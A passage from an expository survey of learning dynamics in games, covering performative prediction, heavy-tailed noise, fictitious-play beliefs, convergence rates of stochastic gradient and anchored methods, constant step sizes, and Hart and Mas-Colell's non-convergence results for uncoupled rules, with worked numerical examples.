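Suppose a product becomes more popular as more people use it, so that the mean of the weekly shock is 0.2(x_1 + x_2). The expected price is then 10 − 0.8(x_1 + x_2), so each extra unit lowers it by 0.8. The true payoff gradient at equal quantities x is 9 − 2.4x, and the Nash quantity is 3.75 units per firm. Firms that treat demand as given assume instead that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. They estimate the gradient as price − 1 − x_i, which has mean 9 − 2.6x at equal quantities, and they settle at 9/2.6 ≈ 3.46 units each.

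This happens because the algorithm converges to the zero of a function that is not the payoff gradient. The noise is not the cause. Given the firms' quantities, the price's deviations from its mean are unpredictable, so the errors are martingale-difference noise and the usual proof of convergence to that zero applies.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, study games of this kind. Their players are typically organisations that train predictive models on data that react to those models. For example, several mapping apps forecast travel times, and their route recommendations change the traffic they are forecasting. The derivative of a player's expected payoff has one part that holds the distribution of the data fixed and another that comes from the response of the distribution. For firm i these are

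9 − 0.8(x_1 + x_2) − x_i and 0.2x_i.

At an interior Nash equilibrium, the two parts sum to zero for every player. At a performatively stable equilibrium, the first part alone is zero, so each player is doing the best it can against the data that current play generates. The firms' limit of 3.46 is performatively stable in this sense.

Convergence to it depends on how strongly the data react. Suppose that with the distribution held fixed the game is strongly monotone with constant α. Let β_i be the most that player i's gradient can change per unit change in the data, and κ_i the most that the distribution of player i's data can shift per unit change in the profile. (The measure of the shift is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) Narang and colleagues require that

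ρ = √(Σ(β_iκ_i/α)²) < 1.

For the two firms, α = 1, β_i = 1 and κ_i = 0.2√2, so ρ = 0.4. The stable equilibrium is then unique, and repeated retraining converges to it. In each round of retraining, the players take the current distribution as fixed and move to the equilibrium of the resulting game, which gives the distribution for the next round. If each firm starts at 3 units, the mean shock is 1.2 and each moves to 10.2/3 = 3.4 units, then to 3.453 and 3.460.

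Gradient play works under the same condition. Using the current data distribution instead of the one at the stable equilibrium x* changes the gradient by at most αρ‖x − x*‖. This cancels at most a fraction ρ of the pull towards x*, and the remaining pull is enough to move play towards x*. Narang and colleagues bound the mean squared distance to x*. With shrinking steps, the Robbins–Siegmund lemma also gives almost-sure convergence.

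Each firm earns 11.98 at the stable equilibrium and 11.25 at the Nash equilibrium. Both firms overestimate how much extra output depresses the price, so they produce less, which benefits them jointly. A single firm could still raise its profit to 12.13 by expanding to 3.89 units. If higher output reduced demand instead, with a mean shock of −0.2(x_1 + x_2), each firm would earn 7.01 at the stable equilibrium and 7.50 at the Nash equilibrium. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare in general.

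To reach the Nash equilibrium, the firms must account for how demand responds. A firm that knows the response can use price − 1 − 0.8x_i. Otherwise, it can estimate the response from its data while it plays, as in the adaptive method that Narang and colleagues propose. Players who observe only their own payoffs do not need this correction, because the profit a firm sees after varying its output already includes the reaction of demand. The one-payoff method therefore leads to 3.75. The firms that see the price have better information but end up further from the Nash equilibrium because they combine it with a wrong assumption. The one-payoff method is slower, however, and it fails if demand takes longer to react than an experiment lasts.

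*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to any learning rule with vanishing average regret, meaning that in the long run the player does at least as well on the observed data as any fixed action would have. If all players use such rules, choosing at random among all the profiles played so far is approximately performatively stable, with an error of at most the largest average regret. This guarantee covers the whole history of play, so the last iterate may keep moving.

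### Rare but very large shocks

Draws can be i.i.d. and still have infinite variance if very large shocks are not rare enough. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Heavy-Tailed Games via Median-of-Means*, assume only that the mean of |error|^δ is bounded for some 1 < δ ≤ 2. The error then has a mean, so expected payoffs are still defined, but when δ < 2 the variance can be infinite. If it is, the term γ_n²E_n‖w_n‖² in the distance-based proof is infinite too.

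Gradient play can still converge under these conditions. With i.i.d. shocks of this kind, Σγ_nξ_n converges almost surely if Σγ_n^δ is finite, which holds for steps of 1/n and any δ above 1. So in the two-firm game the quantities still converge to 3 with probability 1, even though their mean squared distance from 3 can be infinite in every round. However, a single extreme shock can affect output for a long time. If a shock of 1,000 occurs in week 100, each firm's output jumps by 10 units, and 99% of the effect takes about 360 more weeks to disappear.

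Earlier methods for heavy-tailed noise use clipping, which shortens any gradient estimate longer than a threshold. The players must choose the threshold, and clipping can bias the estimates. Sun and colleagues use the median of means instead. In each round, a player takes many draws at the same profile, divides them into blocks, averages each block and uses the median of these averages. For example, suppose the true gradient is zero and nine draws give estimates of 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, 1, −1, 0 and 40. Their mean is 4.4, but the averages of successive blocks of three are −0.33, 0.67 and 13, so the median of means is 0.67.

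The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, so the estimate is generally biased. The bias disappears as the blocks grow, because the block averages then all concentrate near the true mean. Sun and colleagues choose the number of blocks so that, with m_n draws in round n, the error is at most of order

(ln n/m_n)^((δ−1)/δ)

except with a probability of order 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bound fails in only finitely many rounds. After that the error shrinks to zero, and in a strongly monotone game with bounded actions play converges almost surely to the equilibrium. The proof does not need Σγ_n² to be finite, so it also covers steps of 1/√n.

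The median of means relies on independence more than gradient play does, because the median is reliable only if the blocks are independent. It also needs about 225 draws at the same profile for the error bound to hold in round 1,000. In simulations of electricity users who adjust their consumption to a common price, it did better than clipping, especially when the noise was symmetric.

### The belief that opponents are i.i.d.

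So far the i.i.d. assumption has described nature, the game theorist's name for the source of random events. Players can also hold an i.i.d. belief about each other. Fudenberg and Kreps point out that fictitious play is what a Bayesian would do who believes that the opponent uses the same unknown mixed strategy in every round, whatever has happened before. (The initial beliefs must have a particular form, called a Dirichlet distribution, for which each observation simply adds one to a count.)

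A modeller who assumes that demand is i.i.d. may well be right, but a player who assumes that an opponent's choices are i.i.d. is wrong while the opponent is also learning. In the earlier example of matching pennies with logit responses, player 1 expected player 2 to play heads with probability ½, but the true probability was 0.83 because player 2 was responding to player 1's past choices.

Fudenberg and Kreps call this an internal inconsistency, since the players have no reason to think their opponents are so different from themselves. In a milder version, players believe that their opponents will eventually settle on a fixed strategy. Even then, each player in effect assumes that the others will settle before he or she does.

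A player's belief that the opponent's choices are i.i.d. can stay wrong forever, even when the frequencies it predicts are correct. In one example, two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If player 1 chooses option 1 and player 2 chooses option 2, they earn 2 and 1 respectively. They earn 1 and 2 if the choices are reversed, and nothing if they choose the same option. Under fictitious play with suitable identical starting beliefs, they choose the same option in every round. Each plays option 1 two thirds of the time in the long run, which matches the mixed equilibrium. They earn nothing, whereas independent choices with these frequencies would earn each player an average of ⅔ per round.

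The i.i.d. belief becomes correct only if the players' actual choice probabilities converge, and convergence of past frequencies is not enough for this. Fudenberg and Kreps consider players whose beliefs approach the observed frequencies and whose behaviour approaches a best response to these beliefs. If the players' choice probabilities stay close to some profile, the frequencies also stay close to it by the law of large numbers, and so do the beliefs. The opponents are then almost stationary. If the profile is not a Nash equilibrium, some player will eventually notice a better response and switch to it, so the probability of staying close to the profile for ever is zero.

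The result also holds for some averages that weigh past rounds unequally. A player who suspects that opponents change can use only the most recent √n rounds, because this window still grows without limit. An average that always puts a fixed weight on the latest round does not work, because it never stops fluctuating.

Whether choice probabilities converge depends on the game and the learning rule. In matching pennies, the players' belief that their opponent has fixed choice probabilities becomes correct in the limit under stochastic fictitious play, but never under ordinary fictitious play.

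Large populations make it more plausible to believe that opponents' play is i.i.d. If thousands of people play each role and strangers meet at random every round, a player's current opponent is not reacting to what that player did in earlier rounds. The population may still be learning, but a single player has almost no influence on it. Fudenberg and Kreps use such settings mainly to explain why players would maximise their immediate payoff instead of trying to manipulate their opponents.

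### Players who also learn nature's distribution

Players may also have to learn how nature behaves. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002; journal version 2004) studies what such players can end up believing. It analyzes the possible resting points of learning, which it calls self-confirming equilibria, without modeling the learning process itself. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and these beliefs agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about things the player never sees.

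When nature's draws are i.i.d., players learn the distribution if they see nature's move after every round. If they see only their opponents' actions, they may not learn it, but they don't need to when each player's payoff depends only on everyone's actions and that player's own private information. In that case, knowing how often the opponents choose each action is enough to find the best response, and the strategies in self-confirming equilibria are the same as in Nash equilibria with correct beliefs.

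When players see less than this, a wrong belief can last forever. Suppose a player can stay out and receive 0, or go in and receive either 2 or −1, depending on nature. A player who thinks the bad outcome has a probability above ⅔ stays out and so never learns how likely it is. Similarly, the firms that settle at 3.46 units see prices that fit their assumption that an extra unit lowers the price by 1, and they would have to study other quantities to discover the mistake.

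Dekel and colleagues use this framework to criticise models in which players hold different beliefs about nature yet play a Nash equilibrium. In one example, nature picks left or right with equal probability, and an informed player always copies nature's choice. Two observers can each take a safe payoff of ¾ or bet on the informed player's action. Observer 1's bet pays 1 if the action is left, and observer 2's pays 1 if it is right. If each observer believes their own winning action has probability 0.9, both bet, and this is a Nash equilibrium given their beliefs. But after enough rounds, both would see that left and right are equally common and that a bet is worth only ½, so they would take the safe payoff.

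They also consider environments that are not i.i.d. If nature draws once and for all, players learn only about that draw, like the firms with a lasting demand shock. If nature first picks a distribution at random and then draws from it independently every round, players learn that distribution, and the others nature could have picked no longer matter. If the process changes over time but has stable long-run frequencies, as with the persistent good and bad weeks, those frequencies replace the i.i.d. distribution, provided the players treat the order of their observations as irrelevant. More sophisticated players would notice the pattern and use it, as a firm does when it raises output after a good week.

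## Speed of convergence and constant step sizes

An almost-sure convergence theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but does not bound the error after any finite number of rounds. Suppose the two firms use steps of 0.1/n, which satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. The difference between their quantities is multiplied by 1 − 0.1/n in week n, so it shrinks roughly like n^−0.1. After 1,000 weeks 47% of the initial difference remains, and after a million weeks 24% remains. The theorem applies to these firms, but convergence is too slow to be useful to them. We can distinguish good step sizes from bad ones by their rate of convergence, which bounds the error in round n.

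### The 1/n rate in strongly monotone games

The distance-based proof for strongly monotone games produced a recursion for the mean squared distance E[D_n]. In late rounds its term L²γ_n² is negligible next to 2μγ_n. Without that term, steps of c/n give

E[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 − 2μc/n)E[D_n] + c²ν²/n².

Suppose that E[D_n] is at most K/n. For the bound to hold in the next round too, it must fall by K/n − K/(n + 1), which is slightly less than K/n². The pull towards equilibrium lowers it by 2μcK/n², and the noise raises it by c²ν²/n². The bound therefore carries over from round to round if (2μc − 1)K ≥ c²ν². The smallest such K is

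K = c²ν²/(2μc − 1),

and it exists only if c is above 1/(2μ). (The first few rounds may need a larger K.)

The best choice is c = 1/μ, which gives a mean squared distance of about ν²/(μ²n), so halving μ quadruples the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy. For players who don't know μ, it is better to choose c too large than too small. A c ten times too large makes K about five times larger, whereas with a c ten times too small, the initial error shrinks only like n^−0.2, and reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. A large c causes overshooting at the start, but using steps of c/(n + b) with a suitable b prevents this.

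For the two firms, this bound is 2σ²/n, five times the long-run value of about 0.4σ²/n given earlier. With σ² = 4, the long-run value implies a typical distance of 0.04 units after 1,000 weeks.

Steps of n^−p with p between ½ and 1 avoid the threshold on c. The error then settles near γ_nν²/(2μ), which is of order n^−p, because there the pull, 2μγ_nE[D_n], balances the noise, γ_n²ν². This rate is slower, but players don't need to know μ to choose the steps.

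No rule can improve on the order 1/n in general. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) describes this rate as optimal and notes that with exact gradients and a Lipschitz v, the distance shrinks geometrically. The slow convergence in these games is therefore due to noise. *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves the 1/n rate for the last iterate of a gradient method under constraints. It also proves that, for merely monotone problems, the same kind of single-step method can fail under every step-size schedule.

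### Measuring the error in merely monotone games

Distance to equilibrium is a poor measure of convergence in merely monotone games. If a single player's payoff is −εx²/2 with tiny ε, the player at x = 1 is far from the optimum but can gain only ε/2 by moving there. The gradient is so weak that reaching the optimum can take arbitrarily long. Convergence rates for these games therefore describe how quickly play comes close to satisfying the equilibrium condition.

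The gap is the largest violation of the variational inequality:

gap(x) = max over feasible y of ⟨v(x), y − x⟩.

The gap is zero exactly at the solutions. When payoffs are concave in each player's own action, it is at least as large as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In the bilinear game with v(x) = (−x_2, x_1) and actions between −1 and 1, the gap equals |x_1| + |x_2|. If actions are unrestricted, the gap is infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium, so researchers take the maximum over a bounded set instead.

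The gradient-mapping norm works without such a restriction. It is

L‖Π(x + v(x)/L) − x‖,

the distance that a projected gradient step of size 1/L would move play, multiplied by L. Without constraints it is simply ‖v(x)‖. At an equilibrium on a capacity limit, the gradient-mapping norm is zero even though v is not.

Averages of past actions converge faster than any known one-sample rule for the last iterate. *Stochastic Linesearch Methods for Stochastic Variational Inequality Problems* (2026) quotes the classical bound of Juditsky and colleagues, which after K rounds is of order

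LR²/K + σR/√K,

where R is the diameter of the feasible set and σ² the noise variance. The second term soon dominates, so the error is of order K^−1/2 and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a last-iterate bound for round T alone is easy to obtain if the players know the horizon T, the total number of rounds. They can run any rule whose average strategies come close to equilibrium for T − 1 rounds, then play those averages in round T. An any-time guarantee rules out this trick because it must cover every round without knowledge of T.

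Cai and colleagues can turn averages into last iterates when gradients are exact and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy. Each player plays the average of the outputs so far of an underlying learning rule. The rule needs the gradient at its n-th output, which by linearity equals n times the gradient at the n-th average minus n − 1 times the gradient at the previous average. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting error is of order 1/n. Noisy gradients make this calculation unreliable because it multiplies their errors by n and n − 1.

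### Why an unknown horizon cost accuracy

Tikhonov regularisation gives almost-sure convergence in merely monotone games from one noisy gradient per round, but the theorem does not include a rate. Finite-time bounds came much later. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) improved the bound from order T^−1/10 to T^−1/7, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two papers from 2026 then reached T^−1/4 for games with constraints when the horizon is known, but only t^−1/5 in round t when it is unknown: *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Regularized Gradient Methods for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Ito, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

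A count of the errors explains the exponent ⅕. Suppose the steps are of order t^−a and the players add a pull of strength t^−e towards a fixed point, so that the modified game is strongly monotone. Three errors remain:

- Noise keeps play at a typical distance of order t^−(a−e)/2 from the modified game's equilibrium.
- That equilibrium moves as the pull fades, by at most order 1/t per round. Play closes only a fraction t^−(a+e) of the distance per round, so it lags behind by up to order t^−(1−a−e).
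- The pull itself distorts the game by an amount of order t^−e.

All three are equal when a = 3/5 and e = 1/5, the exponents that Zheng and colleagues use. If the players know the horizon T, they can keep the pull constant at T^−e. The target then stays fixed, the second error disappears, and the best exponents become a = 3/4 and e = 1/4. If T is unknown, the bound on the lag would not shrink with these faster exponents.

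### Anchoring and the noiseless comparison

Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, use the faster exponents anyway and obtain t^−1/4 with constraints and an unknown horizon. Their method adds anchoring, an idea that goes back to Halpern in 1967, to gradient play. In each round the players first move part of the way back to their starting point x_0 and then take a gradient step:

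x_{t+1} = Π((1 − β_t)x_t + β_t x_0 + γ_t v̂(x_t)),

β_t = 2/(t + 2) and γ_t = 1/(H(t + 2)^¾).

Here v̂ is a single noisy estimate at the current profile. H can be the Lipschitz constant L if the noise variance is bounded, but must be larger if the variance grows with the squared distance from x_0.

Anchoring is closely related to regularisation. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* that it amounts to a gradient step in a strongly monotone game with a pull of strength β_t/γ_t towards x_0. Here that strength is of order t^−1/4. The difference lies in the proof, which compares play with the sequence x̄_t that the same rule would produce from the same start without noise, instead of tracking a moving equilibrium.

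The first half of the proof concerns only this noiseless sequence. Without constraints, rearranging the rule gives

v(x̄_t) = (x̄_{t+1} − x̄_t)/γ_t − (β_t/γ_t)(x_0 − x̄_t).

The sequence stays bounded, and its successive changes are of order 1/t. Dividing these changes by a step size of order t^−3/4 gives a term of order t^−1/4, and the second term is of the same order. The payoff gradient therefore shrinks like t^−1/4, even though the proof does not show how far x̄_t is from an equilibrium. For games with constraints, the argument comes from *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026), which treats the projection's correction as one more vector in this equation.

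The second half bounds the distance between actual play and the noiseless sequence. Monotonicity ensures that the gradient steps do not push the two apart except through a small overshoot, and anchoring pulls both towards the same point. With noise of variance at most ν²,

E‖x_{t+1} − x̄_{t+1}‖² ≤ ((1 − β_t)² + L²γ_t²)E‖x_t − x̄_t‖² + γ_t²ν².

In each round, anchoring reduces the mean squared distance by a fraction of order 1/t and noise adds an amount of order t^−3/2, so the mean squared distance is of order t^−1/2. The typical distance is the square root of this, which is of order t^−1/4. Since the gradient mapping is Lipschitz, its expected norm at the actual profile is also of order t^−1/4, as is the expected gap over any bounded set.

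With steps of order t^−p, the noiseless error is of order t^−(1−p) and the typical distance from the noiseless sequence is of order t^−(p−½). Choosing p = ¾ makes these two orders equal. Cai and Zheng can take p = ½ and obtain a rate of t^−1/2 because their players observe exact gradients. With persistent noise, the distance from the noiseless sequence would not shrink at p = ½.

In the bilinear game, suppose the players start at (1, 0) with H = 1 and noise of total variance 1. The noiseless sequence is about 0.2 from the equilibrium after 10,000 rounds and 0.06 after a million. Noise adds a typical deviation of 0.05 at 10,000 rounds and 0.02 at a million. Convergence is reliable but slow, because halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

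| Source | Action sets | Horizon | Order of last-iterate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues | bounded | known | T^−1/7, up to logarithms |
| Zheng and colleagues | closed and convex | known | T^−1/4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | closed and convex | unknown | t^−1/5 |
| Ito and colleagues | bounded | known | T^−1/4 |
| Ito and colleagues | bounded | unknown | t^−1/5 |
| Sohrabi and colleagues | unrestricted | unknown | t^−1/4 |
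| Kim and Alacaoglu | closed and convex | unknown | t^−1/4 |

Sohrabi and colleagues introduced the noiseless comparison for games without constraints. They measured the error by ‖v(x)‖, which need not be zero at a constrained equilibrium. Kim and Alacaoglu replaced it with the gradient-mapping norm. Sohrabi and colleagues credit ChatGPT in their acknowledgements with proposing the comparison, after it had found a sign error that invalidated their earlier proof.

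### Expected error and almost-sure convergence

All the bounds in the table hold in expectation, so by themselves they do not give almost-sure convergence. The almost-sure theorem of Koshal and colleagues does not apply to the anchored rule either, because the theorem requires a + e to be below 1 and here the sum is 1.

Comparing play with the noiseless sequence can close this gap, using the Robbins–Siegmund lemma. The inequality for the squared distance between the two also holds conditionally on the past. Since the sum of γ_t² is finite and the sum of β_t is infinite, the lemma implies that this distance tends to zero with probability 1. The noiseless sequence is bounded and its gradient mapping tends to zero, so it approaches the set of equilibria, and so does play. If the equilibrium is unique, play converges to it almost surely. This argument gives no almost-sure rate. *On the Convergence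 of HalpernSGD* (2026) similarly treats the convergence of an anchored gradient method to the solution nearest the anchor separately from last-iterate bounds, which rest on estimates in expectation.

### Faster rates and what they require

The rate t^−1/4 may not be optimal. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a lower bound of order t^−1/2 for the expected gradient norm, and leave open whether a method with one sample per round can reach it. The optimal expected rate in finite zero-sum games is t^−1/3 even with payoff-based feedback, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*.

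Kim and Alacaoglu reach a rate of t^−1/2 with a second method that evaluates each random draw at both the current profile and the previous one. The difference between the two evaluations shows how the gradient has changed, and most of the noise cancels because both contain the same shock. The players use it to update a running estimate of the gradient. A computer simulation can reuse a shock in this way, but a firm generally can't observe what last week's quantities would have earned under this week's demand unless it knows enough about the market to calculate it.

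In *Dual-Anchoring Accelerates Stochastic Fixed-Point Iteration*, Lee (2026) obtains a convergence rate of T^−1/3, up to logarithms, with one sample per round and a known horizon. His theorem covers maps that never move two points further apart. In a co-coercive game, a suitably small gradient step is such a map, so the theorem improves on the bound of Chandak and colleagues, which corresponds to t^−1/6 for the gradient norm. A gradient step in the bilinear game moves points further apart, so Lee's result does not extend to monotone games in general.

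Players who use anchoring to make the current profile approach equilibrium at this rate also accept a weaker guarantee on their accumulated payoffs. Kim and Alacaoglu's regret bound, which limits the total shortfall against a fixed profile, grows like T^¾, while good no-regret rules keep each player's shortfall to order T^½.

### Constant steps with persistent noise

With a constant step the noise in each new observation always has the same influence, so play generally cannot converge to a point. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, ask instead where play spends its time. They begin with two zero-sum games in continuous time, where play follows

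dX = v(X)dt + σdW.

W is a two-dimensional Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and σ measures the strength of the noise.

Their first example is the bilinear game. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. The noise adds 2σ² per unit of time to the expected squared distance, and the gradient removes nothing, so

E‖X(t)‖² = ‖x_0‖² + 2σ²t.

If play starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium with σ = ½, its typical distance after 100 units of time is about 7. Random fluctuations sometimes bring play closer to the equilibrium, but the expected time to first reach any given distance smaller than the initial one is infinite. Play has no stationary distribution to describe the long-run share of time it spends in each region.

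In the second example, u_1 = x_2²/2 − x_1²/2 and u_2 = −u_1. The payoff gradient is −x, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1. The expected squared distance now changes at the rate 2σ² − 2E‖X‖², so it tends to σ². In the long run, play has a normal distribution centred on the equilibrium. It is within σ of the equilibrium about 63% of the time and within 2σ about 98% of the time.

The same calculation bounds the hitting time τ_r, the time when play first comes within r of the equilibrium. Before then ‖X‖ exceeds r, so the squared distance falls on average by at least 2(r² − σ²) per unit of time. The total fall needed is ‖x_0‖² − r². Hence

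E[τ_r] ≤ (‖x_0‖² − r²)/(2(r² − σ²)) for σ < r < ‖x_0‖.

With σ = ½, an initial distance of 3 and r = 1, the bound is 5.3 units of time. Without noise, play would take 1.1 units. The bound becomes infinite as r approaches σ, although the true expected time stays finite even for radii smaller than σ.

Play in the second game also returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, with probability 1. This is consistent with the concentration around equilibrium because the time between returns can be extremely long. For example, if play starts at distance 3 from the equilibrium and σ = ½, the stationary density at the starting point is about 4 × 10^15 times lower than at the equilibrium.

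### From continuous time to rounds

For rounds with a constant step γ, Lotidis and colleagues prove similar results for the whole family of rules that accumulate gradients and apply a mirror map. In a strongly monotone game there is a radius r_σ beyond which the pull outweighs the noise. Its square is proportional to γ/μ and increases with the noise variance. For gradient play without constraints, the expected number of rounds until play comes within r > r_σ of equilibrium is at most

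‖x_0 − x*‖²/(2μγ(r² − r_σ²))

if play starts outside that radius. If the equilibrium is interior and the noise is spread smoothly enough, play converges in distribution to a unique stationary distribution. The long-run share of time within r is at least 1 − r_σ²/r² for balls inside the action sets, so it is at least 75% within 2r_σ.

In null-monotone games, by contrast, where ⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ is always zero, as in the bilinear game, the expected distance measure grows without limit if the mirror map meets a regularity condition, as it does in unconstrained gradient play. When play proceeds in discrete rounds, overshooting adds to the effect of the noise. With γ = 0.1, the overshoot alone doubles the squared distance in the bilinear game about every 70 rounds. This drift describes the average, and individual runs may behave differently for long periods. Shrinking the steps does not prevent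 the drift if Σγ_n² is infinite, as with steps of 1/√n. With bounded actions, play cannot escape to infinity, and in simulations by Lotidis and colleagues it gathers near the extremes of the action sets.

Many games lie between these two cases. Lotidis and colleagues expect play to wander in directions where nothing pulls it back and to stay near equilibrium in the others, but they leave a general theorem to future work. In the contribution game, for example, two players want their contributions to add up to 6, and play stays close to the set of equilibria while drifting along it. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the players' gradient errors are independent with variance 1. The total then keeps fluctuating around 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The difference between the contributions follows a random walk, with a standard deviation of about 14 after 10,000 rounds.

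### Choosing between shrinking and constant steps

A constant step size is faster and simpler than a shrinking one, but it sacrifices exact convergence. Lotidis and colleagues note that practitioners usually prefer constant steps because shrinking ones need careful tuning and can make learning very slow. The example of the two firms illustrates this tradeoff. In the table, demand shocks have variance 4.

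| Step size | Weeks until the difference between the firms falls to a tenth | Typical long-run distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.12 |
| 1/(n + 3) | 27 | tends to 0 |
| 0.1/n | about 5 billion | tends to 0 |

Shrinking steps are nearly as fast as the larger constant step and keep improving if they are well tuned, but are useless in practice if they are badly tuned. A badly chosen constant step does less harm, since halving it roughly doubles the waiting time and halves the long-run mean squared error. Firms that know they will adjust N times, where N is large, can also choose a constant step of ln N/(2μN). The final mean squared error is then of order ln N/N, almost as good as with the best shrinking steps, though the firms again need to know μ.

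This comparison assumes that the game stays the same. If demand shifts late in the process, a constant step also adapts much sooner.

In games with several equilibria, a constant step can also change which equilibrium the players end up near. Williams, in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play* (revised 2018), studies players who update their beliefs about the opponent by

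new belief = old belief + ε(latest action − old belief),

with a constant gain ε, where the latest action counts as 1 if the opponent chose the action in question and 0 otherwise. Unlike the shrinking gain of ordinary stochastic fictitious play, a constant gain puts more weight on recent rounds, which makes sense if the opponent is still learning.

In one of his examples, two players earn 3 each if both choose action 1 and 4 each if both choose action 2. If their choices differ, the player who chose action 1 gets 2 and the other gets 0. With small payoff shocks, the learning dynamics have a stable equilibrium near each of the two matching outcomes. Under a shrinking gain, beliefs settle permanently near one of these equilibria. Under a constant gain, a run of unusual shocks eventually moves beliefs from one to the other. As the gain tends to zero, beliefs converge in distribution to the path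 of the mean dynamics over a fixed span of rescaled time, but this does not rule out later escapes.

Williams shows that the expected time to escape is approximately

c_0 exp(S/ε),

where S measures how unlikely the easiest escape route is. Small reductions in the gain therefore have a large effect. If the exponential factor is 1,000 at one gain, it is a million at half that gain. The two equilibria generally have different values of S. As ε shrinks, the equilibrium that is harder to leave claims almost all of the time in the long run.

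In symmetric games with two actions, players with a small constant gain spend most of their time near the risk-dominant equilibrium, where each plays the better reply to an opponent who chooses either action with equal probability. In the example, this is action 1, which earns 2.5 on average against such an opponent, while action 2 earns 2. The players therefore earn about 3 each most of the time, although both would prefer the equilibrium where they earn 4. This pattern may take a very long time to appear, because at small gains the players can stay near their first equilibrium for longer than anyone would observe them.

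## Theorems and examples of non-convergence

Every convergence theorem so far restricts the game, for instance to monotone, potential or two-player zero-sum games. Some such restriction is necessary for convergence when players adjust smoothly and do not know each other's payoffs. Several theorems make this precise, but they cover fewer learning rules than later summaries often suggest.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

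A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on the player's own payoff function and on what everyone does, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient play and fictitious play are both uncoupled. The requirement is natural, since a firm rarely knows its rival's costs. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because the players could compute the equilibrium x* from everyone's payoffs and follow dx/dt = x* − x.

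Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study rules of the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i).

In the theorem's setting, players adjust continuously and without randomness. Each player i's adjustment rule F_i is continuously differentiable and depends on the current profile but not on the history of play. Each game has a single equilibrium, and play must converge to it from every starting point. Small deviations must also die out exponentially, so the eigenvalues of the linearised rule at the equilibrium must all have negative real parts. Under the theorem, there are games around which no uncoupled rule meets these requirements for all nearby games.

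One of these games comes from James Jordan (1993). Three players each choose between two actions. Each player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the next player and 0 otherwise, with player 1 coming after player 3. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability ½.

Now suppose player 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 for choosing action 1 when player 1 chooses action 2. For player 3 to be indifferent again, player 1 must choose action 1 with probability 1.04/2.04, or about 0.51. The equilibrium moves to (0.51, ½, ½), although player 1's payoffs have not changed.

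A convergent rule must keep player 1 at rest at (0.51, ½, ½) in the changed game and, because it is uncoupled, in Jordan's game too. The same holds if 0.51 is replaced by any probability close to ½, so ∂F_1/∂x_1, the derivative of player 1's speed with respect to player 1's own probability, is zero at the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of these three derivatives, which is zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

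Convergence is difficult because a player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium keep someone else indifferent, and the player's own payoffs contain no information about what those probabilities should be. Gradient play in Jordan's game illustrates the result. Player i's payoff gradient is v_i = 1 − 2x_j, where j is the next player, and the Jacobian has eigenvalues −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. The complex pair has positive real part, so play spirals away from the equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the game is not monotone.

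The problem also arises with pure strategies. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players choose points in a disc and receive −‖x_i − φ(x_j)‖², which is concave in the player's own action. Near the centre φ(z) = 2z, so each player wants to be at twice the other's position. Further out, φ also rotates the point, which leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium. A player can't rule out that the opponent wants to stay at one point whatever happens, in which case convergence requires the player to settle at the best reply to that point. So a convergent rule must draw each player towards the best reply to the other's current position. But near the centre, this makes the players drive each other outwards, away from the equilibrium.

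The theorem still allows uncoupled rules to converge in particular families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell's examples include two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. A player who knows that a game belongs to such a family can sometimes infer something about the other players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's.

A correlated equilibrium is a weaker outcome than a Nash equilibrium. In it, a device such as a traffic light recommends actions at random, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. In every finite game, several uncoupled rules guarantee that the past frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, even though the players have no such device.

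### Reaching equilibrium by random search

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* that the convergence results change when players can move at random. They study finite games in which every player sees everyone's actions after each round. They ask how many past rounds players must recall if their rules are stationary, meaning that the rules stay the same over time.

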